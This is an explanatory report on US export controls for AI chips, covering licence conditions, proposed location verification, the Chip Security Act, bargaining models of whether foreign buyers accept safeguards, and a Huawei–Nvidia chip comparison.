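# Would buyers of US AI chips accept safeguard conditions when Chinese chips are available?

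## What does the United States ask of foreign buyers of AI chips?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which an accelerator divides among thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. An AI data centre links thousands of accelerators, and the largest link hundreds of thousands.

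A few American companies supply most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs, while Google and Amazon design their own and mostly rent them out through their cloud services. None of the four runs a factory for advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all advanced chips, so a competitor with a good design still has to find a plant that can produce it in volume. Nvidia also has an advantage in software, because developers have been writing programs for its CUDA platform since 2007 and moving those programs to another maker's chips takes work.

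The main alternative to US AI chips is the Ascend line from the Chinese company Huawei. A buyer in the Gulf, South Asia or Southeast Asia who dislikes Washington's conditions can in principle buy Ascend chips instead. Whether such buyers would accept the conditions anyway depends first on what the conditions are.

### How an export licence carries conditions

An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled item abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which also cover some goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US export law if American technology or equipment was used to make it, as is true of every advanced Nvidia chip. The rules therefore cover even a server with these chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

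BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main category of controlled AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that also have high performance density. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. Analysts often express the computing power of a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount.

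The seller applies for the licence, not the buyer. The application lists the chips, the quantity, the destination, the company that will use them and the purpose. BIS reviews it with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and can approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions. Those conditions bind the seller, and a licence can also require the buyer to acknowledge and follow them. Moving the chips later to another country, or to another owner in the same country, may require a separate licence. A buyer who breaks the terms risks penalties and being added to the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods.

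The official rules for sales to China itself include such terms. In January 2026, BIS allowed case-by-case licences for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required three things for approval: testing before export, a volume cap of 50%, and screening by the recipient of its own customers so that nobody barred from buying the chips could use them remotely.

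A safeguard condition is any duty that a buyer must accept to receive the chips. The duties in the H200 policy apply to companies and their staff, as do nearly all the terms that foreign buyers have faced so far. Those terms cover who may own the data centre, who may rent computing time on it, what the operator must report and whom it must let in to inspect.

### Safeguards in the chip itself

A hardware-enabled safeguard is carried out by the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that the manufacturer installs. One example is proving where the chip is. Nvidia's data-centre chips, starting with the H100, already support part of this technology, called remote attestation. Each chip has its own secret key, which it can use to sign a report on the firmware it is running, and a distant server can check the signature. Customers use this to confirm that a machine they rent is genuine and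 that nobody has tampered with it, but attestation does not show where the chip is.

Nvidia also has software that can help locate chips. It first offered monitoring software of this kind as an option. On 30 November 2026, however, it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The software can track processors for US government audits.

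What exists only as a proposal is a legal duty to have chips prove their location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The best-developed method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
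2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, which shows that this particular chip answered.
3. The server measures the round trip. If it took time *t*, and signals travel at most at speed *c*, the chip can be no farther away than *c* × *t* / 2.

Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. The method therefore places the chip only somewhere within a circle around the landmark, but that is enough to show that it has not gone to China, provided that a landmark is near and the chip's key is still secret.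 Other proposals go further and would add geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or a kill switch that the seller or a government could trigger remotely.

The American chip industry has said different things in public and in private about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the legislation, gave to *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put that in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine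 asked. Foster wants his bill to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it much more credible.

### From the Gulf licences to the diffusion rule

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened them a year later. From 17 November 2023, sellers also needed licences for countries on several existing lists of security concern. One of these lists, Country Group D:4, covers missile proliferation and includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies. Sales to Gulf buyers therefore needed US permission years before some of those buyers won large chip authorisations.

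The 2023 rule also required sellers to get a licence to supply any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips went to a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. BIS reminded exporters of this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to put the whole world under one system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence for advanced chips to every country and then relaxed the requirement by tier. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, sets out the three groups:

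| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany | Few limits |
| 2 | Everyone else, including the Gulf states, India, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia | A cap for each country |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Close to a ban |

The cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end GPUs. A government could double it by giving Washington certain assurances. BIS could also approve a data-centre operator as a "validated end user," a status described in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). An approved operator received its own allowance in return for meeting security and reporting standards. The rule therefore let countries and companies obtain more chips by accepting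 more conditions.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the withdrawal came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The episode is weak evidence of what terms a Tier 2 buyer would have accepted, because American chip companies were also protesting and the new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's policy.

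### The November 2026 rule

For the next eighteen months, the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations but was not enforced, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) settled the matter. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. It went on public display on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

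The rule formally repeals the worldwide licence requirement and the rest of the diffusion system, with a few technical exceptions. It restores the earlier licensing rules for the older lists of countries, which include the Gulf states. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means moving chips after export to a user or country that the licence does not allow. This is a large change for the four Southeast Asian countries. Before the rule, a seller could generally ship advanced chips to a locally owned data centre there without a licence, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent company. Malaysia's government reacted to the change within days.

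The other main provision concerns remote access. A company in Shenzhen that cannot import Nvidia chips can still rent them over the internet from a data centre in Johor, and until November this was mostly legal. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. A chip seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, most importantly China. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents at the diffusion rule's conversion rate, which is a small quantity for an industry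 that counts chips by the tens of thousands.

Morrison Foerster points out that the threshold applies to linked data centres combined, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer across several sites that share workloads. The firm also notes that the threshold applies after the sale: an operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese firm. The BIS text covers data centres "wherever located" and is aimed at those in third countries, although some press accounts, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), placed the affected data centres in the embargoed countries themselves.

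Three exemptions matter to buyers. The licence requirement for the five added countries does not apply when the chips go to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. The remote-access provision does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions."

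A data centre in Malaysia must now know its tenants well enough to identify their ultimate owners, whether it belongs to a local company or an American cloud provider, because the remote-access provision applies to both. Only the local company's supplier has to ask the US government for permission for each shipment. BIS also put pressure on host governments: it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and they could face consequences including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

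None of these requirements changes the chip itself. The duties in BIS's summary and explanation of the rule are licences, due diligence on customers and reports. They include no location verification or other hardware-enabled safeguard, and neither does Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes. However, BIS can write conditions into individual licences, which it does not normally publish, so a buyer could have privately agreed to run location software, although no such case is publicly known.

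BIS can attach licence conditions only to sales that need a licence. India is neither on the older lists nor among the five added countries, so an Indian company without Chinese owners or large Chinese customers can generally buy advanced chips without a licence.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to removing that limit. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require a check against diversion for advanced data-centre chips going to any foreign country, whether or not the sale needs a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In June Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a slightly different text as an addition to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to see that every covered chip has a "chip security mechanism" capable of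 showing whether someone has illegally diverted it. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The text allows four forms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another body that the Secretary considers reliable;
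- location checks by ping, through a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or mix of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that no diversion has taken place.

Of the four options, only the ping is clearly a hardware-enabled safeguard in the sense used here. The Secretary chooses among them, and may choose differently for different regions and companies. An American cloud provider in Malaysia could probably satisfy the law by vouching for its own chips. A local owner could do the same only if the Secretary trusted it, and would otherwise face inspectors or pings. If the Act passes, Commerce could therefore carry it out in full without requiring any buyer in the Gulf or Asia to accept a safeguard in the chip, or it could make pings a normal condition of buying American chips.

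Under one clause, the Act must not be read as an instruction to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions. The Act also does not direct the Secretary to demand location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This will only partly reassure foreign buyers, because the clause limits what the Act orders the Secretary to do, and another clause leaves the Secretary's other export control powers untouched.

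The bill's deadlines are slow by the standards of the AI industry. From enactment, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations, and one year to issue a final rule and put the requirement into effect. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, buyers might not face the requirement until the end of 2027. Two years after enactment, Commerce would assess whether stronger mechanisms are appropriate, and would then have up to two more years to require them.

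Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks the deadlines are far too long and the audits are weak, because the March text calls for "periodic" visits rather than surprise ones. An operator who knows the date could move incriminating equipment out first. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the bill's wording supports this point, and Commerce would have to fix the problem in the regulations. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, also requires verification "to the maximum extent practicable," while Huizenga's version ties the duty to what Commerce recommends in its own report.

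Huizenga's text would require the Secretary of Commerce to assess each year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. The Secretary could waive the Act's requirements after finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that existing export control powers have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips being available in sufficient volume without such safeguards. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The drafters evidently took seriously the possibility that buyers would turn to Huawei.

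The Chip Security Act is not yet law. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*), and negotiators then had to settle on one text. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act and two other chip bills in the combined bill. Faisal reports that congressional leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would also target remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies. Both chambers still have to pass the combined bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

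As of early December 2026, no US law or published rule has required a major foreign buyer to accept a safeguard in the chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement comes closest, but it is a seller's term that applies to one class of customer. It is less than a week old, and there is no public record yet of anyone accepting or refusing it. We therefore have to use buyers' responses to other terms, and what they would lose by refusing this one, to infer whether a buyer in Abu Dhabi, Mumbai or Johor would let its chips report their location to an American server when Huawei offers chips that do not.

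## How does a rival supplier change what a buyer will accept?

A buyer that refuses American terms can buy from Huawei, rent computing time elsewhere or go without. The best of these alternatives is its outside option, and the better that option is, the less willing the buyer will be to accept Washington's conditions.

### The acceptance limit

Let *V* be what the American chips are worth to the buyer over their working life, after power and staff, and let *P* be their price. Let *k* be the cost to the buyer of the safeguard conditions. This includes the staff time that goes into reports and inspections, the income from customers whom the operator has to turn away, and whatever the buyer would pay to keep an American server from knowing where its chips are. If *R* is the value of the outside option, the buyer accepts when

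*V* − *P* − *k* ≥ *R*

Rearranging gives the acceptance limit *L*, the most burdensome set of conditions the buyer would accept before preferring its outside option:

*L* = *V* − *P* − *R*

Going without chips costs nothing, so *R* is never below zero. Suppose a rival can deliver *n* chips, each worth *v* to the buyer at a price of *p*. Switching costs *s*, mainly for rewriting software and retraining engineers, and the buyer expects American penalties for using the rival's chips to cost it *f*. Then *R* is the larger of zero and

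*n* × (*v* − *p*) − *s* − *f*

The numbers in this example are invented. A buyer wants 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each American unit is worth $50,000 to the buyer and costs $30,000, so the whole order is worth $5 billion, costs $3 billion and leaves a surplus of $2 billion. A rival's unit costs $25,000 and has the same computing power, but it is worth only $40,000 to the buyer because its software is less mature. Switching suppliers would cost $50 million. For now there are no penalties, and the buyer must choose one supplier or the other.

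| What the rival offers | Value of the rival deal | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $2.00 billion |
| 2,000 units | −$20 million, so going without is better | $2.00 billion |
| 30,000 units | $400 million | $1.60 billion |
| 30,000 units, each worth only $30,000 | $100 million | $1.90 billion |
| 30,000 units, with a switching cost of $200 million | $250 million | $1.75 billion |
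| 30,000 units, with expected penalties of $200 million | $200 million | $1.80 billion |
| 100,000 units | $1.45 billion | $0.55 billion |

A rival's offer of 2,000 units does not change the limit on what the buyer will accept here, because the surplus on so few chips does not cover the cost of switching. An offer of 30,000 units lowers the limit by a fifth, but worse rival chips, harder switching or penalties would each make the drop smaller. The limit falls far enough for ordinary conditions to possibly exceed it only when the rival can fill the whole order.

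The table treats every chip as equally valuable, which is unlikely, because the value of a Huawei shipment can depend on how many chips the buyer needs. A government whose first need is a few thousand chips for its ministries and banks would get most of what it wants from a small rival delivery. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model how great powers exploit economic dependence. They estimate that this power rises disproportionately as one country nears control of the whole supply of an input, so a little diversification makes a dependent country much more secure. But a company that needs 100,000 linked chips to train one large model may have no use for 30,000.

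### When an alternative changes the terms

The two sides may settle well below the acceptance limit. The usual way to predict where they will settle is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side compares a deal with its disagreement point, which is what it would get if they failed to agree. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points.

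Suppose the price is fixed and the deal would be worth $2 billion to the buyer without conditions. Each dollar that conditions cost the buyer gives the US government a dollar's worth of security, and neither side gets anything without a deal. If the conditions cost *k* billion dollars, the buyer gains 2 − *k* billion and the government gains *k* billion. The product of these gains, (2 − *k*) × *k*, is largest when *k* is 1, so they agree on conditions that cost the buyer $1 billion.

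If the rival now offers its 30,000 units, the buyer gets $400 million by leaving the table and $1 billion by staying. Its threat to leave is therefore empty, and a negotiator who knows the numbers can ignore it. Economists long put the $400 million into the disagreement point instead. The product then becomes (1.6 − *k*) × *k* and the answer falls to $800 million, which gives the buyer $200 million of relief from an offer it never took up. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, called that method naive.

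Under the outside option principle, an alternative affects the terms of a deal only if it is worth more than what its holder would get by staying. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, derive this from a game in which two players take turns proposing how to split a dollar. Either may leave after refusing an offer. A dollar agreed one round later is worth *δ* now, where *δ* is a little below 1. The player who responds to the opening offer gets *δ* / (1 + *δ*), which approaches half as the rounds get shorter. An outside option worth less than this share has no effect. If that player's option is worth more, the player gets exactly its value and the other keeps the rest.

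In the example, the conditions start to ease only when Huawei can deliver more than 70,000 units, which makes its offer worth more than $1 billion. At 100,000 units, the buyer can insist on $1.45 billion, and the conditions shrink to $550 million. Between roughly 3,000 and 70,000 units, Huawei is a real alternative that lowers the buyer's acceptance limit but does not change the agreed terms.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton ran a laboratory experiment in which this prediction did well against the conventional one. But the result depends heavily on the rules of the game. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a variant in which a player can leave after the *other* side refuses an offer, as when dealers trade quickly by telephone. A threat to quit is then credible in some equilibria but not in others. The survey calls it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly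 different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

Three departures from the simple game matter for chips. In the first, Washington publishes a rule and refuses to negotiate. A government that can commit to a take-it-or-leave-it offer can demand the most the buyer would accept, so every improvement in the rival's offer beyond the break-even point reduces what the government can demand. A buyer with no alternative would accept a demand of $1.8 billion, but one who could get 30,000 units from the rival would refuse it. The November 2026 rule looks more like a take-it-or-leave-it offer than a negotiation, although BIS still decides licences one at a time, and the fate of the diffusion rule shows that such American offers are not always final.

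Talks can also collapse for reasons neither side controls, such as an election or a smuggling scandal. If the buyer would then buy from the rival, the disagreement point should include the value of the rival's chips, and the $800 million answer may be roughly right.

Finally, the rival's chips may make it easier for a buyer to wait. The outcome of a strike depends on how the two sides fare while it lasts. Likewise, a buyer that can run Ascend chips while its licence application is pending in Washington is under less pressure to concede, even if it would never choose Ascend permanently. This holds only if using the chips does not itself end the talks or bring penalties.

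### Evidence from aid conditions

No one has tested this model on chip exports. The closest large body of data covers World Bank loans, which carry conditions about domestic policy, and Chinese aid, which mostly does not. Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the Bank attached 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. A later study by Clarke and Dolan found that Chinese aid had no effect on how strict the conditions were.

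McLean, in *Negotiating over Transparency*, a 2026 conference paper, thinks the conditions a World Bank borrower will accept depend on whether it could credibly turn to China. Pakistan could, because it votes with China at the United Nations and had 280 Chinese-funded projects, whereas Argentina before 2007 had distant relations with China and no such projects, so it could not. Across 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017, borrowers closer to China accepted fewer conditions. The effect was substantial for reforms of public administration, which can threaten an authoritarian government's hold on power. A country one standard deviation further from China in its UN voting accepted about 1.1 more of these conditions, compared with an average of 2.1 in projects that had any.

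These are correlations, and countries that vote with China differ from others in many ways. McLean also found that borrowers who vote with the *United States* got fewer conditions, so a government can get easier terms by siding with Washington as well as by having another lender. And a borrower can take loans from both lenders, while a chip buyer who accepts Huawei's offer may lose access to Nvidia. But McLean's argument that governments use their bargaining power against the conditions they most dislike probably applies to chip buyers too. For example, a Gulf buyer with some bargaining power would be foolish to use it against paperwork if it mainly objects to a device that reports to a foreign government.

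### After delivery

So far the two sides have signed a deal and kept it. But most safeguard conditions apply after the chips have arrived, when each side's bargaining position is different. Economists call it hold-up when one party takes advantage of the other having already committed money or goods.

In 1971, Raymond Vernon described the classic case, which became known as the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can demand low taxes before it digs, because the host country wants the mine. Once the company has dug the shafts, it cannot move them, so the government can raise the taxes. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as becoming hostages.

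American chips in a foreign data centre are in something like the mine's position. Once the operator has them, it can delay inspectors or secretly rent computing time to a customer it promised to refuse. Washington can punish the operator only if it finds out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls presuppose a way to check how buyers use the chips after the sale but do not provide one.

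A foreign supplier probably loses bargaining power more slowly in chips than in copper. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and did not find the steady loss of power seen in mining. Where technology keeps changing, the foreign company's position weakens very slowly and may even improve. Kobrin studied factories, not exports, but the same reasoning applies to chips because the buyer needs the supplier's next technology. The performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has been growing at "impressive rates," according to Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, so a buyer who breaks the conditions on this generation of chips risks losing access to the next.

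Even a rival too small to affect the original terms weakens this hold on the buyer. In the earlier deal with $1 billion of conditions, the buyer can save that amount by cheating if all the conditions fall due after delivery. A buyer that looks one purchase ahead weighs this saving against the value of the next deal, which is also $1 billion. If Washington is sure to catch it and there is no rival, it loses that full value and gains nothing overall. If the rival can supply 30,000 units, the buyer loses only $600 million and comes out $400 million ahead. With only an even chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average even without a rival.

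Location verification changes the last of these numbers by making cheating easier to detect, but Washington still needs a penalty to threaten. Stronger mechanisms would provide one as well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests cutting violators off from firmware updates, and a kill switch would disable the chips themselves. The seller would then have as much leverage after delivery as before.

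The buyer in the example would accept costlier demands after paying than before signing. It values the chips at $5 billion and their price is $3 billion, so before signing it would accept conditions costing up to $2 billion. Once it has paid, it can't recover the $3 billion. If it already bears $1 billion of conditions and has no rival supplier to turn to, it would accept up to another $4 billion of demands rather than have the chips switched off. These demands could concern its other trade with China, or something unrelated to chips.

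A sensible buyer counts the risk of later demands as a drawback of the safeguard. If those demands would take as much from the buyer as possible, the deal is worth signing only when the chance of facing them is below one in four. With 30,000 rival units on offer, the chance has to be below one in six, because the buyer gives up a better alternative by signing.

American terms can change suddenly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a US government letter in 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model, with tighter guardrails. The restriction was brief and applied to AI models rather than chips, but anyone deciding whether to give the US government some control over a data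 centre for five years will remember it.

Washington can therefore make buyers more willing to accept conditions by giving up some of its power to make later demands. If it could convince the buyer in the example that the chance of such demands was 5% instead of 20%, their expected cost with no rival supplier would fall from $800 million to $200 million, and the buyer could accept ordinary conditions that cost $600 million more. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Clayton and colleagues similarly conclude that a dominant country can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because more countries then join its economic network. The difficulty is making the commitment credible. A chip that can report its location but has no shutdown switch is a better assurance than a promise not to use the switch, and a clause that leaves Commerce's other powers intact, like the one in the Chip Security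 Act, is a fairly weak assurance.

### Bids that nobody means to accept

A buyer can gain from asking Huawei for a quote and then buying from Nvidia only because not everyone knows all these numbers. Washington does not know how many Ascend chips Huawei has promised a particular ministry, how well those chips run the ministry's software, or how much the ministry dislikes inspections. A buyer who wants better terms therefore has reason to make its alternative look as good as possible. A public tender is more convincing than a remark to an ambassador. A small pilot cluster is better still, because it costs money that a bluffer might not spend and makes it easier to switch to Huawei if the bluff fails.

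A buyer that gets a bid from Huawei, or even buys from it, may therefore be leaving US suppliers or may be trying to get better terms from them. If it keeps ordering from Huawei after Washington has eased the terms, it is more likely to be leaving.

If the Chip Security Act passes with Huizenga's waiver clause, documenting a large Huawei offer will help a foreign government make the case for a waiver.

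The tactic can also backfire. The United States may punish the buyer for courting Huawei, or may refuse to offer better terms because it doubts the buyer would switch. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that an outside option can even hurt the party that holds it. In its model, a buyer who places a low value on the goods proves it by holding out. If the seller can break off and sell elsewhere, holding out becomes too risky, so the seller finds it harder to tell keen buyers from reluctant ones, and the keen ones no longer always accept at once. In the chip trade, the American side most resembles this seller because it has other customers waiting.

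### Why American chip companies side with the buyers

"The buyer" and "Washington" are each several parties with different interests. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and must each get the result past legislators, companies and agencies at home. A negotiator's win-set is the set of agreements that would pass at home, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

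When few deals would win approval at home (a small "win-set"), negotiations are more likely to fail, but the negotiator also gains leverage because they can truthfully say that parliament would never accept more. Putnam notes that the win-set shrinks as going without an agreement becomes less harmful. An offer from Huawei makes refusing a US deal less harmful, so a foreign government's domestic critics can ask why the country should accept American trackers at all. Congress could shrink the US win-set by passing the Chip Security Act, which would let Commerce officials tell Abu Dhabi that the law leaves them little choice.

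Putnam also observes that a negotiator may find "silent allies at his opponent's domestic table." For foreign chip buyers, these allies are American chip companies, though they speak openly. Their interests align because the most a buyer will pay is *V* − *k* − *R*, so each extra dollar of burden lowers the highest price Nvidia could charge by a dollar. With no rival, $1 billion of conditions lowers that price from $5 billion to $4 billion. Nvidia bears part of the cost, while the security benefit goes to the country as a whole. A rival lowers the highest price further, which gives Nvidia both a sincere and a self-interested reason to warn Congress about Huawei.

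The alliance has limits, because a company that expects to lose its licences altogether will prefer a safeguard. Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use monitoring software. American cloud providers also have mixed interests, because the November 2026 rule burdens their local competitors in Southeast Asia more than it burdens them.

The company that buys the chips and the government that hosts it may be willing to accept different conditions. A data-centre operator in Johor considers its own costs and ignores most of what Malaysia loses by depending on one foreign power. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) identifies this as an advantage of pressuring private companies instead of their governments. US export conditions mostly bind companies, so Washington may get a company to agree to a safeguard that the host government would have refused.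 The government may then object or legislate against it.

Domestic politics can also prevent a government from keeping its promises. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a negotiator sincerely agrees to something and then cannot get it ratified, and he thinks the American separation of powers makes foreign partners warier for this reason. An administration can assure a Gulf ruler that location checks will never become a kill switch, but it cannot bind the next Congress, so the buyer has to allow for a reversal even if it trusts the negotiator.

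### What the formula leaves out

Some governments would refuse at any price to let foreign devices report from their territory, as a matter of pride. A very large *k* can represent this refusal, but it does not help predict which governments would refuse, or whether they would object less if a local agency ran the server.

Alliances are a larger omission. A Gulf monarchy that relies on the United States for its defence also has its security to consider when it bargains over chips. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that a dominant country's power comes from its ability to combine threats across separate relationships, so that a country that refuses a demand in one loses something in another. Security guarantees can have the same effect as rewards. Both threats and guarantees make a buyer willing to accept stricter conditions in a chip deal, though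 neither appears in the contract. A close American ally that agrees to strict terms may want air defences as much as GPUs, and a country without such ties might refuse the same terms.

The model also covers only one buyer at a time, so it omits the effect of each buyer's choice on the others. Developers write software for chips that many people use, so each large customer that moves to Ascend makes Ascend a little better for the next one, and each customer that stays with Nvidia does the same for CUDA. Conditions that lose the United States only one buyer this year could lower the acceptance limits of several others a few years later. No buyer would take that effect on the others into account when deciding.

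## How good are Huawei's AI chips, and how many can it export?

In the bargaining example, a rival's offer eased the safeguard conditions only once it exceeded 70,000 units. Whether Huawei could make such an offer to a real buyer depends on how good its chips are and whether it could spare tens of thousands for one foreign customer after supplying its customers in China.

### Chip against chip

Chipmakers state speed in PFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of arithmetic operations per second. The figure depends on the number format, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations each time the numbers get half as long. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new piece of text. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor.

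| Chip | On sale | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips, one way | Maker's figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.0 at 16-bit, 2.0 at 8-bit | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | Yes |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.78 at 16-bit | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | Speed and link only |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
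| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 at 8-bit, 2 at 4-bit | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | Yes |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 at 8-bit, 2 at 4-bit | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2 at 8-bit, 4 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.1 TB/s | Yes, as planned |

Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the plans for the 950 and 960 in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The 910C's speed is calculated from Xu's statement in the same speech that 384 of the chips deliver up to 300 PFLOPS. Much of the other chip data comes from a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The older 910B, which made up most of Huawei's AI chip output in 2024, has 64 GB of memory and one processor die instead of the 910C's two, and runs at roughly half the 910C's speed.

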